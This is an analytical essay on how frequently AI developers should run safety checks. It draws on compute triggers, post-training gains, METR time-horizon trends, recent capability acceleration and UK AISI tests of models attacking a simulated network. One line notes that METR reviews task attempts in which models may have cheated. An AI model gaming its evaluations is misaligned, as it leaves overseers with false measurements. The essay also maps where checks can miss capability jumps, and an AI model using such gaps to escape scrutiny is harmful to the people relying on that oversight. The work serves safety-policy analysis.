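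The amount of work also depends on how many versions of the model the staff test. OpenAI planned to cover four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, then models with safeguards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, takes the 2x rule to require tests of both versions every time. That makes eight sets of tests per round and 32 in a run that ends at 16x.

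Outsiders could judge these schedules better if developers published how long their checks take. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) is a paper on the safety commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. It recommends that the companies disclose who will run the tests, what resources the testers will have, and how many weeks or months they will be given.

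If a check takes two weeks and training stops each time, the 4x rule extends the 90-day run to 104 days, because only the check on day 22.5 interrupts it. The 2x rule interrupts it three times and extends it to 132 days. The developer can use the chips for other work during the checks, but under the 2x rule the new model arrives six weeks late. Developers would face considerable commercial pressure to avoid such a delay.

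The developer can instead keep training while the staff test a saved snapshot. The results then describe an earlier version of the model, and they are most out of date early in the run. A two-week check that starts on day 11.25 ends on day 25.25, when the model has 2.2 times as much effective compute as the snapshot and the second check is already due. If the check starts on day 45, effective compute grows by only 1.3x before the results arrive. A 2x rule is therefore hardest to follow at the start of a run, when effective compute doubles fastest.

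A strict deadline is also hard to plan for when the length of a round of checks is uncertain. According to a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's original rule required each round to finish within three months of the end of the last one, but nobody knew how long a thorough round would take. The contributor presumed that this had caused the three-day overrun. If a round takes between two and five weeks, staff have to start within eight weeks of finishing the last one to be sure of meeting the deadline. If they start later, they may have to cut the elicitation short.

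More checks also mean more false alarms. METR warned in 2023 that researchers might fail to build tests that reliably gave early warnings without "constantly sounding false alarms". If each check has a 5% chance of triggering by mistake and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10% with two checks, 19% with four and 77% with 29. The real chances would probably be lower, because checks on snapshots of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. Hillebrandt suggested that automated tests could correct statistically for the number of comparisons, but this makes each test less sensitive to a real jump.

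Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, a false alarm could delay training. If the stronger safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training while it analysed the risk. If the test proved too cautious, staff would have to build new tests and get the board's approval to change the policy before training resumed. A company that went through this several times in one training run would be tempted to raise the alert level or test less often.

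Much of the burden of checking comes from making every check a full one. In the 90-day run, a developer could run automated tests every day and hold full checks on days 11.25, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90. This adds a check on day 67.5 to the 2x schedule and cuts the longest wait between full checks from 45 days to 22.5. If training stopped for two weeks at each full check before the last, the run would take 146 days, two weeks longer than under the 2x rule alone.

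## Gains that training compute does not count

A rule that requires a check each time training compute grows 4x relies on more capable models taking more compute to train. GPT-5 was an exception. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of the earlier GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training. A rule that counted only training compute would not have required a check of GPT-5.

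### How a model improves after pre-training

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill or get it to use one it already has. It usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so it adds little to total training compute. Effective compute, as defined in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, doesn't capture the gain either, because the measure depends only on the pre-trained model.

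Reinforcement learning can also take little compute. For R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, which brought total training compute to about 1.04 times the pre-training amount.

Developers can also give the model agent software and tools such as a web browser. Agent software is an ordinary program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, keeps notes and sometimes divides a task among several copies of the model. Developers can add both without changing the weights, in which case training compute stays the same.

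Finally, a model can use more computation at run time, while it works on a task. It can reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. This computation isn't training, so it doesn't count toward a trigger based on training compute.

A developer could detect all of these gains by testing the finished system with its tools and a generous run-time budget. But such testing is most of the work of a capability check, and developers use a trigger to decide when to run one.

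### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on the same scale as training compute. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. To calculate it, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute C, then its score with the technique added. They estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score:

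compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights. Its developers trained a second copy, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and its answer was the one the verifier rated highest. With this help it outscored a version with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

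Davidson and colleagues interpolate when no model provides such a direct comparison. On another maths test, using 200 times as much compute raised the score by 20 percentage points, while a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better training method was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

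| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20x on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought, which has the model reason step by step | Over 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Verifier | Over 26x on maths | About 0.05% | 200x |
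| LATS, agent software that tries and revises several solutions | Over 10x on programming | None | About 80x |

Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, so a single one could exceed Anthropic's 4x interval. But these figures are from 2023 and apply to particular benchmarks, and the researchers had little confidence in any one of them. They ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they relied on may have used tests that favored a new technique. Some comparisons also used poorly trained baselines. The estimates for chain of thought were much lower with other models.

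The measure is also unreliable when more training compute barely improves performance. One combination of fine-tuning and majority voting had a measured gain of 1,200,000x on a maths benchmark, which reflects the small effect of extra compute more than a huge improvement from the techniques. For tasks that a model can't do without agent software, the gain has no meaningful value. Developers also cannot safely multiply the gains of several techniques, because a second technique may fix the same errors as the first.

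### When reinforcement learning shows up in the count

The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly from a very small base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the gains from run-time computation and reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 100-fold increase in run-time computation raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, a 10-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score about as much as a 3-fold increase in run-time computation. Ord also cites estimates that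 a 1,000-fold increase in run-time computation improves performance about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute.

At these rates, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is worth about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 2.2. The table applies this to a model whose reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of its pre-training compute.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total | Compute-equivalent gain |
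|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09x | 2.2x |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8x | 2.2x |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5x | 2.2x |

Raising reinforcement learning compute from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute gives a gain of about 4.6x but doesn't quite double total training compute, so a rule that requires a check when the total grows 4x would not require one. The next tenfold increase would require a check, though the gain is only 2.2x. The rule is therefore too loose when reinforcement learning uses a small share of the compute and too strict once it uses most of it. According to a chart from xAI that Ord cites, Grok 4 had reached roughly the 100% level by July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind.

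These rates are rough. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and that Ord read the slopes from a few data points. Better learning algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' much smaller experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If the slope doubled in the example, each tenfold increase would be worth 4.6x, and the first would take only 9% more training compute.

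### Longer reasoning and bigger budgets

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain of o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It then calculated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9x the compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several maths and science benchmarks and a few pairs of models, the gain was around 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x. The reasoning training probably increased compute by less than 20%.

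Some of that gain came from models reasoning better and some from models reasoning for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, so Epoch AI compared both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to separate the two effects. Training and run-time computation contributed about equally, or roughly 3.2x each for a 10x gain. This assumes that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI considers plausible but could not confirm. Ord gives run-time computation a larger share, attributing most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to their use of about 30 times as much text to reason.

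If either estimate is right, the result of a capability check depends heavily on the run-time budget that the testers choose. A user with more money can exceed that budget without changing the model's weights. In one of the coding examples that Davidson and colleagues collected, a small model given 1,000 times as many attempts outscored a model trained with about 100 times as much compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (words or parts of words) to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at a third of the cost. At the fastest rate, a task that cost $10,000 at the time of a check would cost $1,000 a year later, about what Anthropic's 2023 tests allowed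 per attempt. Cheaper chips and faster software for running models reduce the cost of using a model that has already passed its check, but part of the fall comes from new, smaller models and does not help the older one.

The gains are also uneven across subjects. Epoch AI found almost no benefit from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, and the largest benefits in areas such as maths and programming, where software can check the answers. Software can also check whether a cyberattack in a test environment worked, so reasoning training probably improves hacking ability faster than it improves advice on laboratory work.

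### Why the second trigger runs on calendar time

Anthropic had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and elicitation, so it used calendar time to decide when they required a new assessment. Version 2.2 of its policy required a full assessment after six months' worth of these improvements, up from three months in the first version, even if effective compute had not grown by 4x. The policy links to the paper by Davidson and colleagues, which measures such improvements as compute-equivalent gains. As described above, a developer would have to measure this gain separately for each dangerous capability, and again for each new model because it can change with scale.

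A calendar rule also covers discoveries made outside the company. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques are cheap enough for a wide range of people to develop. A user who writes better agent software for a released model has no duty to report it. A developer that checked only after changing its own model would never test that combination, but scheduled checks can include the latest public techniques.

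Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment at any time, even if neither trigger had been met. Each assessment also had to include an informal forecast of how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next assessment. Anthropic called such forecasting an open research question.

### Whether the gains arrive steadily

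Months are a good substitute for a metric only if the gain is roughly the same each month. Anthropic informally estimates that post-training brings a 3x gain per year, which would be 1.7x in six months. But Epoch AI's central estimate is that the move to reasoning models brought a 10x gain, equal to 25 months of progress at Anthropic's estimated rate.

Progress can be very uneven even when the yearly average is steady. A developer that finds one 5x technique every 18 months gains about 3x a year on average. But it gains 5x in one of every three six-month periods and nothing in the other two.

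Progress within a single stage of reinforcement learning is uneven too. Khatri and colleagues trained models on maths problems and found that the success rate followed a curve that is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1. Increasing compute from a quarter of C_mid to C_mid raises the success rate from 28% to 40%. The next quadrupling raises it to 52%, and the one after that raises it to only about 58%. If a developer used compute at a constant rate, the success rate would rise fastest at the start. Using the first C_mid would add 20 percentage points,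 and using the same amount again would add fewer than 7.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time in one run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. A developer could use such a fit to estimate whether a model will reach an alert level before the next check. However, the prediction was for maths problems similar to those used in training, and it worked only for stable training recipes. A curve fitted to maths results might be of little use for predicting a dangerous skill that the developer never rewarded directly.

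The curve also cannot predict improvements to the recipe. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% just by increasing the numerical precision of the calculations in the model's final layer. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights had been producing slightly different probabilities, and greater precision reduced the mismatch. An engineer could make such a change in an afternoon without setting off either trigger.

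A larger model may also gain more from the same training method. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and finds that larger ones learn more efficiently from reinforcement learning, although the advantage levels off. So the same six months of improvements could add more capability to this year's model than was measured on last year's.

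### OpenAI's more frequent improvements

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Other evidence from that period is consistent with this. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to OpenAI's focus on post-training. But OpenAI did not say how often it improved models without a major new training run or how large the improvements were.

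OpenAI's framework suggests that a generation of improvement took about 20 weeks, or 4.6 months, in 2024. One of its criteria for "Critical" self-improvement is a model that achieves a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and OpenAI gives four weeks as an example. A generation of improvement could therefore fit between two checks six months apart.

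It is less clear whether improvements will continue to need so little extra compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase would be a major training run by any definition. Ord expected the increases that need little compute to end after roughly one more step beyond GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. Gains from tools, agent software and better recipes do not face the same limit.

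### A 5x technique one month after a check

Suppose a developer finishes a full safety check on 1 January. Its rule requires another check after a 4x increase in effective compute, measured on the pre-trained model, or after six months. On 1 February, its engineers fine-tune the model to work with new agent software. The fine-tuning takes 1% of the original training compute and makes the model as good at hacking tasks as one trained with five times the compute.

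| Measure | Reading on 1 February | When it leads to a check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.01x | Not until it reaches 4x |
| Effective compute of the pre-trained model | 1x | Not until it reaches 4x |
| Calendar | One month of six | 1 July |
| Automated hacking tests of the finished system | 5x | 1 February |

If the capability threshold was 3x above the model's level on 1 January, the model crosses it on the day the engineers finish, and the developer finds out five months later. A three-month rule would cut the delay to two months. If the same 5x gain had been spread evenly over 18 months, the model would have gained only 1.7x by 1 July, and the check would have happened before the model crossed the threshold.

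The two kinds of progress can also combine. Suppose the developer pre-trains a new model that reaches 3.9x by late June, and the technique works equally well on it. The total gain would be 19.5x without a check. The technique might help the new model less, so this is close to the worst case, but a safety buffer sized for a 4x gain would be far too small.

The remedy in the last row of the table takes the least effort. The developer runs automated tests whenever it adopts a new technique, and runs a full check if the scores jump. The tests must use the technique, or they will measure the old system. Regularly scheduled checks are still necessary for techniques that outsiders discover and for gains that the automated tests miss.

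OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this. It covers new agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including those used only inside the company, and significant changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model. It also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. But it covers smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Staff who expect a 1% fine-tuning job to change little could therefore release the update without running the tests that would reveal a 5x gain.

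## How large the gain between two checks has been

Automated tests of finished systems are the best public evidence of how much models improve over a few months. Most published results compare released models, so they measure the gain between snapshots only indirectly.

### Time horizons

METR introduced the most widely cited measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. It pays human experts to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than a person on a two-hour task.

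METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. A model attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts. METR then fits a curve relating success to task length and finds the length at which the success rate is 50%. The runs could in theory take a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because runs break and people have to review attempts in which the model may have cheated.

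Using 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

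If the horizon doubles every T days, its growth over t days is:

growth = 2^(t/T)

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 1.4x | 1.9x |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 2.0x | 4.2x |

At the fastest rate, a doubling every 89 days, if a model could do one-hour tasks half the time at one check, its successor six months later could do four-hour tasks equally often. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which means growth of 2.2x to 3.3x in six months. It gives no range for the 89-day figure.

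Anthropic's old rule called for a check at every 4x increase in effective compute, which is a different measure from the 4.2x in the table. At the central estimate of 30x a year, effective compute grows 5.5x in six months. Nobody has shown that a given multiple of effective compute corresponds to a fixed multiple of the measure in the table.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a newer METR update published in November 2026, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

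### How reliable the growth rates are

METR's estimates depend on which tasks it uses. When METR moved to the larger task set, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These and similar revisions for other models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The 1.55x increase for GPT-5 is nearly as large as three months of growth at the 131-day rate.

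The estimates for single models are also imprecise. The range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. That is about equal to six months of growth at the fastest rate, so a developer could not tell from two such measurements whether a model had gained as much as the trend predicts or hardly anything.

Part of the uncertainty comes from how long people take to do the tasks. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that an error in these times as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

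The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every human time were half its true value, every model's horizon would be halved too, and the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. A 10% error in the 89-day figure would put six-month growth between about 3.6x and 4.9x. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

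A developer can therefore be more confident in the growth rate than in the level. But a capability threshold is a level, so knowing that the horizon triples in six months doesn't help much if the estimate of the starting point could be off by a factor of two.

The same multiple of the horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

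Frontier models passed through that easy range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably inflates growth rates that include those years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was already above the range, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.5, nine months later, had a horizon 5.3x as long, which is a doubling about every 113 days. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but at this rate the horizon would grow about 3x in six months instead of 4.2x. Each doubling above the easy range also represents more ability than a doubling within it.

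All of these figures are for tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic scoring favour cut-and-dried tasks over the messy ones in real jobs. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI for research, where the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

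His objection applies more to some dangers than to others. Automating AI research requires judging which experiments are worth running, and METR's results suggest that models are improving more slowly at that kind of judgment. METR's growth rates are probably a better guide to progress in hacking, where software can check the result.

### From one released model to the next

A trend averages over many models, but a developer's checks compare particular ones. The table uses METR's January 2026 estimates.

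| Earlier model | Later model | Time between releases | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | Claude Opus 4 (101 minutes) | 3 months | 1.7x |
| o3 (121 minutes) | GPT-5 (214 minutes) | Nearly 4 months | 1.8x |
| Claude Opus 4 (101 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 6 months | 3.2x |

The first two gains are about what a 131-day doubling time predicts, and the third is somewhat larger than the predicted 2.7x. METR later corrected a calculation mistake that had affected these measurements, so the exact multiples may be slightly off.

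Some gains have been much larger than the trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, as Ho and colleagues' score does. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 in December 2024, each raised the record on the index by about 6 points. The record has since risen by about 15 points a year, so each model brought nearly five months of progress at that rate. A developer that checked its best model just before o1-preview and again three months later, when o1 came out, would have found a gain of about 12 points, or almost ten months of progress.

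OpenAI described o1-preview as an early version of o1, so the second step is more like a gain between two snapshots of the same model than most public comparisons are. But release dates can make progress look more sudden than it was, since OpenAI may have improved its internal versions gradually and released only two of them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon. It compares several possible curves by how well each predicts held-back results. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

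A more recent gain came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and the company reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend. Two months of ordinary progress would have added 2.3 points, so if Opus 4.6 was on the trend, the total gain was about 8 points, which would previously have taken seven months.

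*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, estimates that the same gain equals 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would take it from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. At the usual rate of 89 days per doubling, this would take about eight months. The estimate assumes that the old relationship between the index and the horizon still held for a much stronger model. METR could not confirm the result because its tasks did not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

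Anthropic's next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the old line and scored below Mythos Preview. A developer testing only its latest release would have seen a large gain in April and then a decline, even though it still had Mythos Preview, the stronger model.

### Faster progress since October 2025

From August to October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to data on unreleased models. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on its index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

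Six months at that pace bring as much progress as about 11 months did before, with a range of 9 to 17 months. If the score rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute was growing 30x a year before the speedup, it would now grow 4x in 2.6 months instead of 4.9, and about 25x in six months.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. Under a rule based only on training compute, checks would therefore have been no more frequent than before, while the capability gained between them nearly doubled.

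The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. At that pace, a developer with safety checks scheduled every six months could finish three models between two checks, and could also be using the third to build a fourth.

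The public evidence for the acceleration is incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic thought the report was "missing too much" and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

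According to Infobae, METR also acknowledged that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look fast by comparison. METR said it would not be surprised if the true increase in pace were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x.

Including the unreleased models changes the estimate considerably. Before METR added the newest ones, Anthropic's estimate was 1.7x. thezvi concedes that, with public models only, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well.

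A developer's plan for its checks should depend on whether capability jumped once or the pace of gains doubled. After a single jump, the old interval would be adequate until the next jump, which might be years away and would be hard to foresee. If the pace has doubled, every future interval of the same length contains twice the old gain. The 6-point steps of 2024 also look less exceptional now, because dprkay reads a trend of 29 points a year from METR's chart, and at that rate a 6-point gain takes ten or eleven weeks.

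### Cyberattacks

The clearest results on a dangerous capability come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. An early snapshot of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer snapshot finished it in 6 of 10.

The Institute's test of two Mythos Preview snapshots is a rare published comparison of one model at two stages of development. The number of complete attacks doubled from three to six, but each snapshot had only ten attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference. If the snapshots were equally capable and the nine successes were split between them by chance, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. The result is consistent with either a large gain in a short time or almost no gain.

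The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is harder to dismiss because it also appears in the benchmark scores. It would have mattered to anyone defending a small company. When a model stops halfway through an attack, a skilled human may still have to finish it, but if the model completes 3 attacks in 10, the attacker only needs to be willing to try several times.

OpenAI's safety classifications also rose quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cyberattacks, as a precaution. On 1 September, it classified Astra as "Critical". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help.

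The two classifications were almost seven months apart, but OpenAI had determined on 7 August that Astra might already be Critical. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its release date, 5 February, and then waited six months, the next check would have been due on 5 August. A developer on that schedule could have gone from its first High model to a possible Critical model between two consecutive checks.

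The classifications cannot show how fast the capability grew. OpenAI's first High classification was precautionary, so the model may have been below the High threshold, and OpenAI gave no date for Astra's crossing. There is also no reason to think the distance from High to Critical is the same for cyberattacks as for biological weapons.

### How steady progress produces sudden success

Long tasks can change from nearly impossible to routine while the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and it succeeds at each with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of completing the task is:

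P(task) = p¹⁰

A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. The next table shows the completion rates for tasks of ten and 32 steps as the failure rate per step halves from one row to the next.

| Success at each step | Ten-step task | 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
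| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 97.5% | 78% | 44% |
| 98.75% | 88% | 67% |

Suppose each halving takes three months and the developer checks the model every three months, giving it ten attempts at the 32-step task. The model will almost certainly fail all ten at the first check, and it has about a 70% chance of failing all ten at the second. It will probably succeed at least once at the third check, and it should succeed in four or five attempts at the fourth. Testers who looked only at completed tasks might see no warning at the first two checks, although the model had been improving at the same rate throughout.

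With a check every six months, the expected success rate would rise from 0.1% to 19% and then to 67%. The developer would have one chance to notice that the model was approaching a dangerous level.

Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting complete attacks. If all 32 steps in the Institute's network were equally hard, a model that completed 30% of attacks would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time, and one that completed 60% would succeed 98.4% of the time. An average such as Opus 4.6's 16 steps therefore contains information that the number of complete attacks leaves out.

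Real tasks are less regular than the formula assumes. A model can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, which raises its success rate above what the formula gives. It may also be unable to do one step, such as getting past a certain kind of firewall. It will then fail every time, however good it is at the other 31 steps, until an improvement lets it do that one. If the obstacle comes near the end, the average number of steps completed might give little warning of that change.

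METR's results for GPT-5 look more like this second case. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate came largely from a mixture of tasks it could do and tasks it could not.

An average over many tasks can still rise gradually, because the model learns to do different tasks at different times. Suppose a model's horizon for 80% success is a fifth of its horizon for 50% success. With the kind of curve METR uses, a fourfold increase in the horizon would raise the average success rate on four-hour tasks from 23% to 50%, and another fourfold increase would raise it to 77%. But a developer whose threshold depended on one four-hour attack might see the model go from never succeeding to always succeeding during one of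 those fourfold increases. A test with dozens of different attacks therefore gives more warning than a test that repeats one attack dozens of times.

### Emergent abilities and forecasting

Researchers argued about such jumps before companies set intervals between safety checks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and larger ones had it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models performed no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted the improvement, because their results were flat.

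Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that improves steadily at each digit will appear to learn addition suddenly, for the same reason as in the ten-step example. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps often became smooth curves.

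For safety checks, both were partly right. A smooth measure is more useful for forecasting, so testers should look for one. But a bank loses no money if an attacker's model completes only 90% of the steps needed to steal it, so the all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and his co-authors criticised often describes the harm better. A developer needs both measures and some knowledge of how they are related.

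More recent work shows that short-range forecasts can succeed. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a reinforcement learning run from the first half, though only for maths problems like those in training.

Even specialists have forecast the overall pace poorly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to thezvi, who also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If the old rate was about 15 points a year, a developer that planned for a 1.3x speedup would expect a gain of about 10 points in six months. At 1.9x the gain would be about 14 points, so the developer would have underestimated it by about 4 points, which is more than three months of progress at the old rate.

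### Successive snapshots of one model

Comparisons of released models don't show how much one model gains during training, which is what a developer most needs to know. METR's data from Anthropic may contain some evidence of this. In the chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two of Anthropic's public models. dprkay guesses that the models in each same-date pair are snapshots of the same pre-trained model, and calculates that their scores are 1.6 to 1.7 points apart.

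A gap of that size is three weeks of progress at 29 points a year, or nearly six weeks at the earlier rate. If the guess is right, the gap reflects a fairly modest gain from additional training on a nearly finished model. Anthropic has not confirmed the guess, and the models may share dates for some other reason.

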